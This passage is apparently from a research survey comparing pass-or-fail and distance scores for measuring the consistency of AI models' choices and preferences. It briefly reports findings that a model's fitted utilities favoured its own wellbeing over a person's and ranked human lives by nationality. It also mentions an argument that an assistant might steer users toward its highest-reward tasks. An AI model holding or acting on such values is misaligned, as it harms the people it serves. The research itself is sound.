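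Each description violates one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. One question compares a boy who throws rocks at cows with a former general who says he would never buy an American product. The descriptions are divided into six blocks, ordered by severity, and each block yields 21 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of probabilities per model and 60 in all.

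Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied the weak utility model (the same as weak stochastic transitivity), which requires one ranking to match the majority choice in every pair. Eight satisfied the high certainty model, which requires the AI model to follow that ranking at least 90 percent of the time in every pair. Thirteen satisfied random utility.

| Model | Weak utility, of 12 sets | High certainty, of 12 sets | Random utility, of 12 sets | Average of all 12 sets |
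|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Satisfies weak and random utility |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Satisfies weak and random utility |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | Satisfies weak and random utility |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | Satisfies weak and random utility |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | Satisfies neither |

Reversing the order of the options had a large effect. With six blocks per model, there were 30 comparisons between the two orders. In 26 of them, the order changed the model's ranking or how it violated transitivity. In eight, it changed whether the set satisfied the weak utility model, and in five, whether it satisfied random utility.

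Gemini came close to being a reversing agent in the fifth block. Its ranking was consistent within each order, but the two rankings disagreed on 20 of the 21 pairs. When swapping two descriptions changes which one a model prefers, the model has favoured the same number both times. Gemini therefore seems to have chosen almost entirely by position, although it passed the weak utility test in both orders.

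Averaging the sets removed most of the violations. Gemini is the clearest case, since none of its 12 sets satisfied random utility but their average did. Wasson and colleagues point out that, because the random utility model is convex, averaging can create agreement with it but never destroy it. Averaging can destroy agreement with the weak utility model. In their example, two sets of probabilities for x over y, y over z and x over z are (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0). Each fits a ranking, but their average, (0.55, 0.75, 0.45), contains a majority cycle.

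Four models had an averaged ranking, and these rankings were nearly the same, with physical care first and loyalty last. Wasson and colleagues call this shared hierarchy an artifact of averaging and write that it matched none of the individual sets. That is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but in their results GPT-5.2 followed exactly its averaged ranking in the fourth block, in both orders.

Their average also combines the effect of reversing the order with the effect of moving to another block. Reversing the order leaves the question the same, so a different answer is hard to defend. Another block uses different descriptions, and someone could reasonably think disloyalty is worse than unfairness in one pair of stories but not in another. The shared hierarchy may also partly reflect severity, because human raters judged violations of physical care to be worse than violations of loyalty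 in every block. A gap computed from the two orders within each block would measure inconsistency more cleanly. The researchers have posted all 60 sets, so others could calculate it.

The low pass rate for random utility also needs careful interpretation. If a model always picks x over y and y over z, random utility requires it to always pick x over z, so picking x even 99 percent of the time is a violation. At least three of the eight sets that satisfied the high certainty model failed random utility. In those sets, changing each probability by at most 0.1 would turn the answers into a perfect ranking. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed, but a distance score would show how many of the 47 failures were this small.

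### Why mixtures fit other experiments better

Random utility did much better in the Llama experiment in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, where clear violations were rare. The experiment's models and questions differed from those of Wasson and colleagues, who also kept the two option orders apart and had no sampling error to allow for. The Llama experiment combined the orders before testing, which can cancel out position bias, and it collected only 20 answers per pair, so small violations would have gone unnoticed.

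The number of options also matters, because seven options create more constraints to violate than five, including some that involve more than three options at a time. Wasson and colleagues checked for violations of these constraints by searching for a mixture of all 5,040 rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of orderings often predicted answers better than a single ordering, but such a mixture can still miss the true probabilities by more than an exact test would allow. They also fitted their mixtures to pooled answers from four prompts and both option orders, without including which prompt produced each answer. An ordering with a weight of 25 percent could therefore be one that the language model uses in a quarter of runs under every prompt, or one that it always uses under a single prompt.

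If the ordering is specific to one prompt, a company that always sends that prompt gets consistent answers. If it appears at random under every prompt, changing the wording won't help. Estimating the weights separately for each prompt would show which is the case.

### When the answer should change

A paraphrase should not change the model's choice, but other edits to a prompt should shift it in a known direction. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with their seven increasingly desirable versions of each statement, starting from statements that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had used to argue that larger models have more coherent values. In the GPT-5.4 family, however, the middle-sized model passed more often than the full-size one, with or without reasoning.

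Ajayi and colleagues also pooled the two option orders, using ten answers in each. If a model always picked the first option, the win rate would therefore be exactly half for every version, and the model would pass with a flat curve. Always picking the first option probably explains few of the passes, since they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

Their pass-or-fail test also ignores the size of violations. A model that chooses the seven versions in 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 percent of comparisons fails because of the drop from 50 to 48, but it would pass if both numbers were 49. Ajayi and colleagues measured how well the nearest curve that never reverses direction fits each set of win rates. On average, that curve explained 93 percent of the variation, although only 59.5 percent of the sets passed the exact test.

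The fit changes the order of the models as well. The pre-trained version of GLM-4.5, which had the lowest pass rate, had the second-best fit of the 16 configurations, at 0.964. Part of the reason may be that the researchers scored it from its probabilities instead of counting 20 answers. Tiny drops then count as failures, while a count of answers would often hide them in a tie. (The measure of fit appears to accept curves that fall steadily as well as ones that rise, so it is more lenient in that respect too.)

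The effect of reasoning is also hard to judge from pass rates alone. For the middle-sized GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the pass rate from 54.1 to 74.3 percent. But in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, it lowered the share of curves with a statistically significant trend by 9 to 12 percentage points. The models may have passed more often partly because their choices responded less to changes in the statements. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fit also improved in all three sizes.

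None of this shows whether reasoning makes a model's answers consistent across prompts, because Ajayi and colleagues averaged over option order and Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off. A direct test would be to run the moral comparisons with reasoning on and measure how much the answers differ between the two option orders.

### Assigned roles

Assigning a persona gives the model information that can justify a different choice. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) accordingly defines consistency as coherent responses across tasks and runs under the same persona. It finds that consistency depends on the persona and is higher when tasks are more structured and the prompt provides more context.

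A role can also affect how consistently the model chooses. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's rationality scores barely depended on demographic details such as age and gender. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) reports a much larger effect for professional roles. Wen instructed OpenAI's o1-mini, now an old model, to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent without a specialty, and ran each agent 100 times on a budget task taken from Chen and colleagues.

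| Agent | Runs with GARP violations, of 100 | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, second version | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Pooling can't explain these results, because Wen scored each role separately. The pass-or-fail test shows no clear effect of specialization, since the first basic agent violated GARP more often than the biotechnology expert. But the CCEI shows a very large effect, because small budget reductions were enough to remove most of the basic agents' violations, while the specialists' violations generally required larger ones.

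The specialists' scores are low enough to raise doubts about the experiment. A CCEI of 0.127 means that the choices contain a cycle in which the agent could have bought each rejected bundle for about an eighth of its budget or less. An agent would have to spend heavily on whichever good was expensive to produce such a cycle. Confusion about the units or errors in processing the replies could have the same effect, and these explanations seem at least as likely as a change in preferences.

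Wen's figures for earlier work are also inconsistent. Wen lists GPT-3.5 with three violations in 100 runs and a mean CCEI of 0.873. If 97 runs had no violations, each had a CCEI of 1, so the mean could not be below 0.97. Chen and colleagues themselves reported means above 0.99. Wen's experiment is therefore weak evidence that professional roles make models less rational, though it shows how much the answer can depend on which score is used.

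### One agent or several

Andrews treats paraphrases and roles differently. He suggests writing the formal choice problem first, describing it in several ways, and putting the answers to all the descriptions in one dataset. Any resulting violations "count" against the model. But he would test consistency only within a single role.

For budget data, the CCEI has the property Andrews wants. Adding purchases never raises it, so the combined score can't exceed the lowest score for any single wording. The agent from the section on prices made two purchases that together had a CCEI of 0.8. If it had made each purchase under a different wording, each wording alone would score 1, and the contradiction would appear only in the combined data.

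When a model chooses from listed options, the benchmark determines whether inconsistency across paraphrases counts against it. The swaps index penalizes a model whose ranking depends on the wording, but the distance from pooled choice frequencies to random utility does not. A model can even reduce that distance by contradicting itself in opposite directions under different wordings. An evaluator who agrees with Andrews about paraphrases should therefore not average over them and then use random utility as the only benchmark.

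The money pump gives a practical reason to agree with him. If a model prefers x to y under one wording and y to x under another, a trader can reword the question before each swap and collect a fee every time. The model's owner loses money even though the model's ranking is coherent under each wording, because all the fees come from the same funds.

Separate scores make sense when each role acts for a different person. A model that buys tea for one customer and coffee for another has two rankings, but each customer pays only for their own purchases. The gap between roles then measures how well the model adapts to its customers. If a company uses several roles to manage one budget, such as a purchasing agent and a finance agent, a trader can exploit the differences between them, so the company also needs the combined score.

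## Does a distance score separate agents better than a pass-or-fail test?

An evaluator can turn any distance score into a pass-or-fail test by accepting only the agents that score zero. If the score is zero exactly when the choices pass the exact test, both tests accept the same agents. The evaluator can also choose a higher cut-off. Because zero is one of the options, the best cut-off separates coherent agents from incoherent ones at least as well as the exact test on the same data.

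This guarantee is weak. How much a higher cut-off helps depends on how well the distance ranks the failing agents. If their distances were random, raising the cut-off would admit coherent and incoherent agents indiscriminately. If the ranking were backwards, the best cut-off would be zero. The evaluator also has to find the best cut-off, and one tuned on a handful of agents may do badly on others.

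On long tests, a distance score can separate agents much better than a pass-or-fail test. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which people chose from 50 menus. Only 4 percent of them had a Houtman-Maks index of zero, but 72 percent had an index of 15 or less. None of 10,000 simulated random choosers scored below 25. A cut-off of 15 therefore accepts 18 times as many people as a test that requires an index of zero, and still excludes every simulated random chooser. Budget data show the same pattern. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses a panel of 154 people with 50 budgets each. Only 20 of them satisfy GARP, although the mean CCEI is 0.870.

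### Four agents on three pairs

A test with 50 menus easily excludes random choosers, but it is harder to compare agents that are inconsistent in different ways. The table shows four agents that choose between pairs of the options x, y and z. One follows the ranking x, y, z in 90 percent of its answers to each pair, and another chooses by coin flip. A third, the Condorcet mixture, draws one of its three rankings afresh for each answer. The fourth, the cycling agent, picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each 90 percent of the time.

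| Agent | Runs without a cycle | Swaps index per pair | Random utility distance | Offers a trader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking followed at 90% | 91% | 0.10 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Coin flips | 75% | 0.50 | 0 | 6 |
| Condorcet mixture | 67% | 0.44 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Cycle followed at 90% | 27% | 0.37 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

In each run, the agent chooses once from each pair. The random utility distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the three probabilities, counting each pair once, so the cycling agent gets 0.7 rather than the Euclidean 0.57. The last column shows the average number of offers a trader needs to run the money pump once if the trader repeats each offer until the agent accepts.

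The three scores disagree about every agent except the one that follows a ranking. To see why, let a, b and c be the probabilities of picking x over y, y over z and z over x. A run contains a cycle if all three answers go the same way round, so the pass rate is

1 − abc − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

An agent's pass rate is low when its three answers all lean strongly in the same direction around the triangle. The coin-flipper doesn't lean either way and produces cycles only by chance, so it comes second.

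The swaps index instead measures how badly the best single ranking predicts the answers. For the cycling agent, the ranking x, y, z is wrong 10 percent of the time on two pairs and 90 percent of the time on the third, an average error of 0.37. No ranking has an average error below 0.50 for the coin-flipper, so the swaps index puts the coin-flipper last and the cycling agent second.

The random utility distance detects only the cycling agent, whose three probabilities sum to 0.7 more than the limit of 2. The other agents all score zero.

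The trader's column puts the four agents in the same order as the pass rate, so repeated pass-or-fail tests rank them better than either distance score for someone worried about exploitation. The swaps index is better for predicting a model's answers from a ranking, because the best ranking correctly predicts 63 percent of the cycling agent's answers but only half of the coin-flipper's.

### One long test or many short ones

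Each test gives only a yes or a no, but the pass rate in the table is a graded score. How much a distance score adds therefore depends on how the evaluator divides her questions into tests.

Suppose a model follows a ranking of five options but chooses against it on either 2 or 5 percent of menus, and an evaluator has to tell which. She has 495 answers, 33 for each of PrefGraph's 15 menus. If she tests whether all 495 answers fit one ranking, the model will almost certainly fail at either rate, and she can only guess. If she counts the answers that depart from the best-fitting ranking and uses a cut-off of 16 to separate the two rates, she will be right about 97 percent of the time.

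But she could apply the exact test to each of the 33 runs separately. A model with the lower slip rate passes about 74 percent of them, and one with the higher rate passes about 46 percent. If she sets the cut-off at 20 passes, she will identify the model correctly about 95 percent of the time. These figures treat every slip as a failure, which is slightly too strict. The distance score raises her accuracy by only two percentage points.

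With a single run of 15 menus, a distance score separates agents no better than a pass-or-fail test, because the best cut-off is zero slips, which makes the two tests identical. The evaluator is right 64 percent of the time.

Pass-or-fail tests do badly on long experiments mostly because evaluators apply them once to all the data. But if evaluators test each run separately, they no longer check answers from different runs against each other. If each run uses only one wording, a model that reverses its ranking when the wording changes will pass every run.

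### Ranking agents by where they fail

Another way to compare failing agents is by which menus their contradictions involve. Ribeiro, in *Comparative Rationality*, counts one agent as at least as rational as another if the first fails the exact test only on sets of menus where the second also fails. Both agents must have answered the same menus. Like the ordering in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, which applies to repeated answers, this is a partial order that leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

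Take three friends choosing beers from x, y and z, an example adapted from Ribeiro.

| | {x, y, z} | {x, y} | {y, z} | {x, z} | Houtman-Maks | Swaps | Failing sets of menus, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x | x | z | z | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | x | y | z | z | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Carla | x | x | y | z | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Ana, Ben and Carla all pick x from the full menu but z from {x, z}. This is Ana's only contradiction. Ben also picks y over x, which contradicts his choice from the full menu a second time. Carla's choices from the pairs form a cycle. Ana is therefore more rational than Ben and Carla, who can't be ranked against each other because each fails on some menus where the other passes.

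The Houtman-Maks index gives all three agents the same score because removing one menu is enough to make any agent's remaining choices rational. The swaps index gives Ana and Ben different scores, but it gives Ana and Carla the same score. Ribeiro knows of no existing index that fully agrees with the partial order, and constructs two that do. The first, shown in the last column, is the share of all possible sets of menus on which the agent's choices are not rational. The second is the average Houtman-Maks index over those sets.

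The share of failing sets is the failure rate an evaluator would get by repeatedly drawing a random set of menus and applying the exact test. So a score can agree with the partial order without measuring distance. With thousands of menus, the evaluator would have to sample sets, and small ones are better because large ones nearly always fail. Sets with no more menus than there are options are enough, since no cycle needs more menus than that.

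Ribeiro applied the order to an experiment in which 189 people chose among four paid tasks. Each person answered all 11 menus and could pick several tasks from a menu. The exact test was passed by 81 people, and the order could rank only about 3 percent of the 5,778 pairs formed by the other 108. The Houtman-Maks index can't reverse the order's rankings, but it gave both people the same score in 23 percent of the pairs that the order ranked.

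These ties matter for cut-offs. An evaluator who accepts everyone with a Houtman-Maks index of at most 1 would accept 113 people. Of the 32 with an index of exactly 1, the partial order ranks 17 below at least one of the other 15. The Houtman-Maks index sorted the 189 people into six levels, while the share of failing sets sorted them into 62. But each person answered each menu only once, so some of those finer differences may be due to chance.

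The swaps index can even reverse the partial order. In another of Ribeiro's examples, two agents choose from the menus {x, y, z, w}, {x, y, w}, {x, z, w} and {x, w}. In that order, the first agent picks w, y, z and w, and the second picks x, w, w and w. The first agent, whose choices vary more, fails on fewer sets of menus but has the higher swaps index, 2 versus 1. Ribeiro suggests that choices can score as more rational on the swaps index just because they are uniform.

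I think the swaps index is defensible here if the contradictions come from slips. The agent that nearly always picks w may rank w first and x second, and have taken x once by mistake. The other agent's choices from the smaller menus put both y and z above w, so if it slipped by picking w from the full menu, it took its third favourite at best. The partial order ignores the size of a slip, which is one of the main things a distance score is supposed to measure.

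### Scores that miss borderline violations

The argument from cut-offs assumes that the distance is zero exactly when the choices pass. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, call an index for purchases accurate if it has this property. They prove that no accurate index of consistency with GARP is continuous, so a tiny change in the data can make it jump.

An accurate index has to jump at a borderline case like the bundle (3.33, 3.33) in the section on prices. That bundle violates GARP, but bundles slightly further along the budget line satisfy it. The index must therefore be zero for bundles just past the borderline, however close they are, and positive on it.

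Every index for purchases therefore has to give up either continuity or accuracy. The CCEI, Varian's index, the distance to the nearest consistent purchases and a version of the swaps index for budgets are continuous but inaccurate, while Houtman-Maks is accurate but not continuous. The choice affects scores beyond the exact borderline. If an agent violates GARP only slightly, the CCEI barely changes, but Houtman-Maks counts a whole purchase as a mistake. Chen, Lanier and Quah see no principled way to decide which is preferable.

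They also show that the inaccuracy is limited, because whenever one of the four continuous indices is zero, an arbitrarily small change to the purchases would make the data rationalizable. Accuracy and continuity don't conflict when the options come from a finite list, and the swaps index has both properties there. They conflict for budgets because a sequence of datasets that all satisfy GARP can converge to one that violates it. This can't happen with a finite list, or with budgets if the benchmark is expected utility with a concave utility function.

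### Comparisons on simulated and human choices

Accuracy and continuity don't determine which index is best at ranking agents that clearly fail. *Computing and comparing measures of rationality* (Mononen, 2023) compared the accuracy of the common indices in simulations. A new type of measure that combines the size and number of violations did better than the others. This fits, since the CCEI ignores the number of contradictions and Houtman-Maks ignores the money at stake. But simulations can only show which measure is best for the kinds of mistakes they include.

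In *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention*, Chung, Doren and colleagues randomly assigned 160 healthy people to take a placebo or one of three drugs expected to improve attention. Each person then chose lotteries from 20 budgets. If the drugs work, a good measure should separate the groups.

The drug reboxetine improved most of the measures. The Bayes factor for an improvement was 239 for the number of GARP violations, 166 for the index based on the CCEI and 72 for Varian's index. A simple count of contradictions thus separated the groups at least as clearly as the two indices that measure their size. (The count is graded, so this isn't a victory for the pass-or-fail test.)

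The swaps index ranked the groups in almost the opposite order, but none of its differences was statistically significant. Chung and colleagues speculate that the index is better suited to random utility than to choices by people who pay limited attention. Another possible reason is that they computed it against one family of expected utility functions, so stable preferences outside that family could worsen a person's score.

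*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) measures how far choices under risk are from expected utility, and finds that people with a CCEI close to 1 differ widely on this measure. When nearly every agent scores at the ceiling, as GPT-3.5 did in its budget test, a stricter benchmark may separate them better than a more precise measure of distance from the old one. But the stricter benchmark also tests a different property, since an agent can maximize a stable utility function without following expected utility.

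### Do the differences last?

A score isn't much use for separating two agents if their order reverses when they are tested again. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined how stable rationality scores are, using eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the convention they follow, anything below 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or more is good.

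In one experiment, 148 people divided money between themselves and their best friend under 40 different budgets. Each person did the task with a diagram, with a slider and with a list of bundles, and then did all three again. The reliability of the CCEI across the three displays was 0.41 in the first round and 0.37 in the second. The reliability of the Houtman-Maks index was 0.32 and 0.28.

Aguiar and Kashaev cite this work as evidence that the CCEI is highly sensitive to the design of the measurement. But the display explains only part of the problem, because reliability was still low when the task was repeated with the same display. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 for the CCEI and from 0.34 to 0.64 for Houtman-Maks, below the standard of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance.

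The more important reason seems to be that people differed too little. More than 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. The real participants were much more consistent than that, but most were about equally consistent. Individual scores were fairly stable in tests with at least 20 choices, and letting people revise their choices didn't make the scores more reliable. Predicting a person's next score from an earlier one produced about twice as much error as predicting the group average for everyone. So a test that detects random choice very well can still be nearly useless for ranking agents that appear rational.

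AI models can answer far more questions than people can because they don't get tired. Nitsch and colleagues could use at most 80 choices per measurement, and in their experiment the number of people who felt very fatigued tripled between the first and second rounds. Suppose that models slip on 2 percent of menus on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between models. The reliability of the measured slip rate is then only about 0.17 with 40 answers per model, but reaches 0.9 with about 1,750. More answers wouldn't improve the CCEI in the same way, for the reason Dembo gives.

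More answers also wouldn't make a score apply outside the setting of the test. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 1,055 people in an investment experiment with two years of their supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables. Consistency in one was uncorrelated with consistency in the other, whether measured by the CCEI, Houtman-Maks, the money pump index or the minimum-cost index. Among 302 other shoppers who completed three experimental tasks, scores on the tasks were moderately correlated. The researchers suggest that consistency is a set of skills rather than a single one. If the same is true of AI models, ranking them by their consistency on portfolios wouldn't show which is most consistent at screening job applicants.

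### An experiment that would decide the question

No published experiment seems to compare a distance score with a pass-or-fail test on AI models with known faults. The choice of score can change how models rank. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the pre-trained GLM-4.5 had the lowest pass rate but the second-best fit. Nobody knows how coherent that model is, so the disagreement can't show which score is right.

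The way around this is to plant the faults. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to respond to differences in utility with a chosen strength, so training a model to choose inconsistently in a chosen way is probably feasible too. An experiment would need at least these groups of models:

- Sound models follow one ranking under every wording, with slips on no more than 1 percent of menus.
- Trembling models follow one ranking but slip on 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent of menus.
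- Cycling models follow a ranking except among three options, where they favour a cycle with varying strength.
- Prompt-dependent models follow one ranking under some wordings and a different ranking under others.

Some models should choose at random or always pick the first option, as controls. The researchers would also have to check on a large separate sample that training produced the intended behaviour. Simulating the same agents in software, with exactly the planned faults, would show whether a score fails even then.

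The distinction between trembles and cycles matters most. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) point out in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* that people's violations of transitivity are a small problem if they result from noisy choice, but not if the underlying preferences are nontransitive. A test of whether a score separates the two should include some trembling and cycling models with the same swaps index. For example, on three pairs, a trembling agent that follows a ranking in 63 percent of answers has an index of 0.37, the same as the cycling agent in the table. But the trembling agent passes the exact test in 77 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent for the cycling agent, and its random utility distance is zero instead of 0.7.

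Every score should be computed from the same number of answers per model, for example 500, 5,000 and 50,000. The menus should include triples and larger sets as well as pairs, because eight of the ten most common contradictions in the experiment that Ribeiro analysed were between nested menus. The answers for the pass-or-fail test may be split into many short runs, since one long run would understate its performance. The random utility distance needs a correction for sampling noise.

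For each score and each fault, the researchers would then plot the share of faulty models caught against the share of sound models wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. A single curve for all faults would mostly reflect how many models with each fault they happened to train. The area under each curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty model gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. The researchers should choose the cut-offs on one set of models and test them on another.

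Measuring retest reliability would mean scoring every model again on fresh answers, and then on new options in another domain. The models would have to differ by realistic amounts, because a set that ranged from perfect consistency to random choice would make almost any score look reliable. Stability under paraphrase needs a separate check with wordings not used in the training. Rewording the questions should leave a sound model's score unchanged, but if a model's choices depend on the prompt, its swaps index for all wordings pooled together should differ from the average of its indexes for each wording.

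I expect the swaps index to do best on trembles, where it should slightly outperform the pass rate, and to do worse than the pass rate on cycles. I expect neither score to work for prompt-dependent models when the researchers compute it separately for each wording. If the pass rate came within a few points of the swaps index even on trembles, there would be little reason to prefer the distance score for sorting models.

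Finally, the researchers should compare each score with two outcomes that don't depend on a definition of incoherence. One is how many fees a simulated trader can collect from the model in a fixed number of offers. The other is how often the ranking that best fits the model's answers to half of the menus predicts its answers to the other half.

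## What a score says about an AI system, and training on it

Even a score that detected every planted fault would measure only how consistent a model's choices are. It would not show whether the choices are good, and some inconsistent choices are sensible.

### Models that score zero

A model that always picks the alphabetically first option follows a ranking, so its swaps index and its distance from random utility are both zero. Shuffling the list would expose a model that always picks the first position, but neither shuffling nor rewording the question would expose this one. The evaluator has to rename the options. If a model switches hotels when the two hotels swap names, it was choosing by name. In budget tests, a model that spends everything on the alphabetically first good likewise never violates GARP. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*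 that a utility function can describe even an agent that does nothing.

Harmful preferences can be as consistent as good ones. A model that always recommends the safest medicine on the list scores zero, and so does one that always recommends the most dangerous. Occasional inconsistent choices don't help to tell the two models apart. When every choice is between two options, replacing each answer with its opposite leaves both the swaps index and the random utility distance unchanged, because the reverse of any ranking is equally rational. The evaluator has to look at the ranking that comes with the swaps index and judge it on grounds other than consistency.

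### Contradictions with good reasons

Some models score badly because they respond sensibly to the options they are offered. For example, a model might choose between two chemistry tutorials but refuse the whole request when the list also includes instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer may well want that refusal, because the longer list reveals something about the person asking. But if the evaluator treats "none of these" as an ordinary option, the model's choices count as inconsistent, because it preferred a tutorial to nothing when the list was shorter.

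A menu can also give the model information it is right to use. Suppose a doctor asks a model to choose between waiting and an antibiotic, and it chooses waiting. A doctor who adds intensive care to the list probably has a sicker patient, so the model might reasonably switch to the antibiotic. This switch violates axiom alpha. To test whether the added option changed the choice by suggesting a sicker patient, the evaluator can describe the patient fully and tell the model that a computer drew the list at random. If the choice still reverses, information inferred from the list was not the reason.

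Evaluators should name such exceptions before they collect the answers, because otherwise they can explain away any conflict. For example, an evaluator who treats waiting as a different option on every menu will never find two answers that conflict, so every model will score zero.

A model may also have more than one defensible set of values, and the separate orderings that Chawla and colleagues found in moral dilemmas could be an example. Or it may have no preference between some options. Suppose an AI careers adviser prefers a teaching job with a bonus to the same job without it, but ranks neither against a nursing job. If it must answer and tosses a coin whenever nursing is involved, its three answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. Its swaps index is a third per pair, but its random utility distance is zero.

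### Whether consistency is the right standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent doesn't have to rank all its options. The usual argument that it must is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. An agent that has the teaching job with the bonus trades it for the nursing job, since it prefers neither. For the same reason, it then trades the nursing job for the teaching job without the bonus, and so loses the bonus. But the agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. To do that it has to remember its past trades. A language model doesn't remember them in a fresh session, so a company relying on this defence would have to record them in the prompt.

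They mainly criticize expected utility theory, which is stricter than the benchmarks behind most distance scores. They note that for many utility functions, no agent could compute perfectly consistent choices in a reasonable time. The theory also offers no guidance on which preferences are acceptable, for example in how they value human and animal lives.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that consistency across all contexts can be dangerous. An assistant that compares its rewards from different tasks has a reason to steer its user towards the tasks with the highest rewards, for example by persuading the user to give easier instructions. They would rather build systems that rank outcomes within a task but not between tasks. Scoring one role at a time, as Andrews recommends, is compatible with this.

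A distance score can be useful even if a model has no obligation to follow a ranking, because it measures how well a single ranking predicts the model's choices. On pairs, for example, a swaps index of 0.05 means that the best ranking matches 95 percent of the answers. Users need predictions whatever they think about rationality. Ajayi and colleagues similarly argue that we can't trust an agent if its choice in one situation doesn't help us predict its choice in the next.

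This reply covers only one kind of predictability. A model that always picks x over y, y over z and z over x is completely predictable to anyone who has seen those three answers, but even the best ranking of the three options gets one answer wrong. A developer who trains a model on the score also can't use this reply, because a training penalty does prescribe consistency.

### Utilities fitted to choices

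A ranking shows only the order of the options. To estimate how strongly a model prefers one to another, researchers fit a utility to each option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They made the models choose between two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model. In this model, the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

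P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a single-utility noise model that allows more noise for some outcomes than for others.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models, and the largest models had cyclic preferences over fewer than 1 percent of triples of options. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Some of these values were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

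A fitting procedure returns utilities whether or not the choices are coherent, so researchers should report a distance with them. The cycling agent from the last section follows its cycle in 90 percent of its answers. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same utility, as it would for an agent that flips coins. It therefore predicts a 50 percent chance for each option in a pair, which is right for the coin-flipping agent but off by 40 percentage points for the cycling agent. Without the size of that error, a reader couldn't tell the two agents apart.

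Mazeika and colleagues report accuracy figures that partly measure how well a single utility function fits a model's choices. But they converted each probability into a yes-or-no preference before checking the prediction, which hides how strong the preference was. A model could score well even if no single utility function came close to its actual probabilities.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) report a distance of the recommended kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of what a person wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models for the most this person would pay for an item. They also presented two offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

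If the answers come from a single utility function in dollars, the answers to the two kinds of question must agree. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay $300 for a room that costs $200, and $240 for another that costs $180. The surplus is then $100 for the first room and $60 for the second. Asked to compare the two offers directly, the model should answer that the second room would have to be $40 cheaper to be as good as the first.

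Ford and colleagues assigned the items the utilities that best fit the answers, then measured the remaining error as the root mean square over all questions. The models' average errors were 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the offer prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the fit could adjust up to 19 utilities to match 38 answers about flights, but only three to match 23 answers about hotels.

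They also tested nine groups of questions per model for exact consistency. Five models failed in all nine groups, while Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four. Qwen had the largest error on hotels even though it looks the most coherent by this count. Its answers probably varied more from run to run, which would inflate the measured error and make a real inconsistency harder to detect. In 2 to 13 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. In those cases, a shopping assistant would buy a different item depending on which kind of question its developer had chosen.

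### Later tests of emergent values

Other researchers have qualified the finding by Mazeika and colleagues. Ajayi and colleagues found that coherence did not rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the comparison between countries using rating scales. A model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but its ratings were more uniform on a five-point scale that included one. Forcing a choice can therefore turn near-indifference into a hierarchy, which would still get a good distance score if it were consistent.

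*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues tested stated preferences, since the models only reported which outcome they preferred. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examined whether such preferences affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the fitting procedure on seven models, and the utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won.

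A panel of language models compared the entries without seeing the promises and picked the one written for the higher-utility outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The panel could recognize better work, since entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of the time. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available, which may behave differently.

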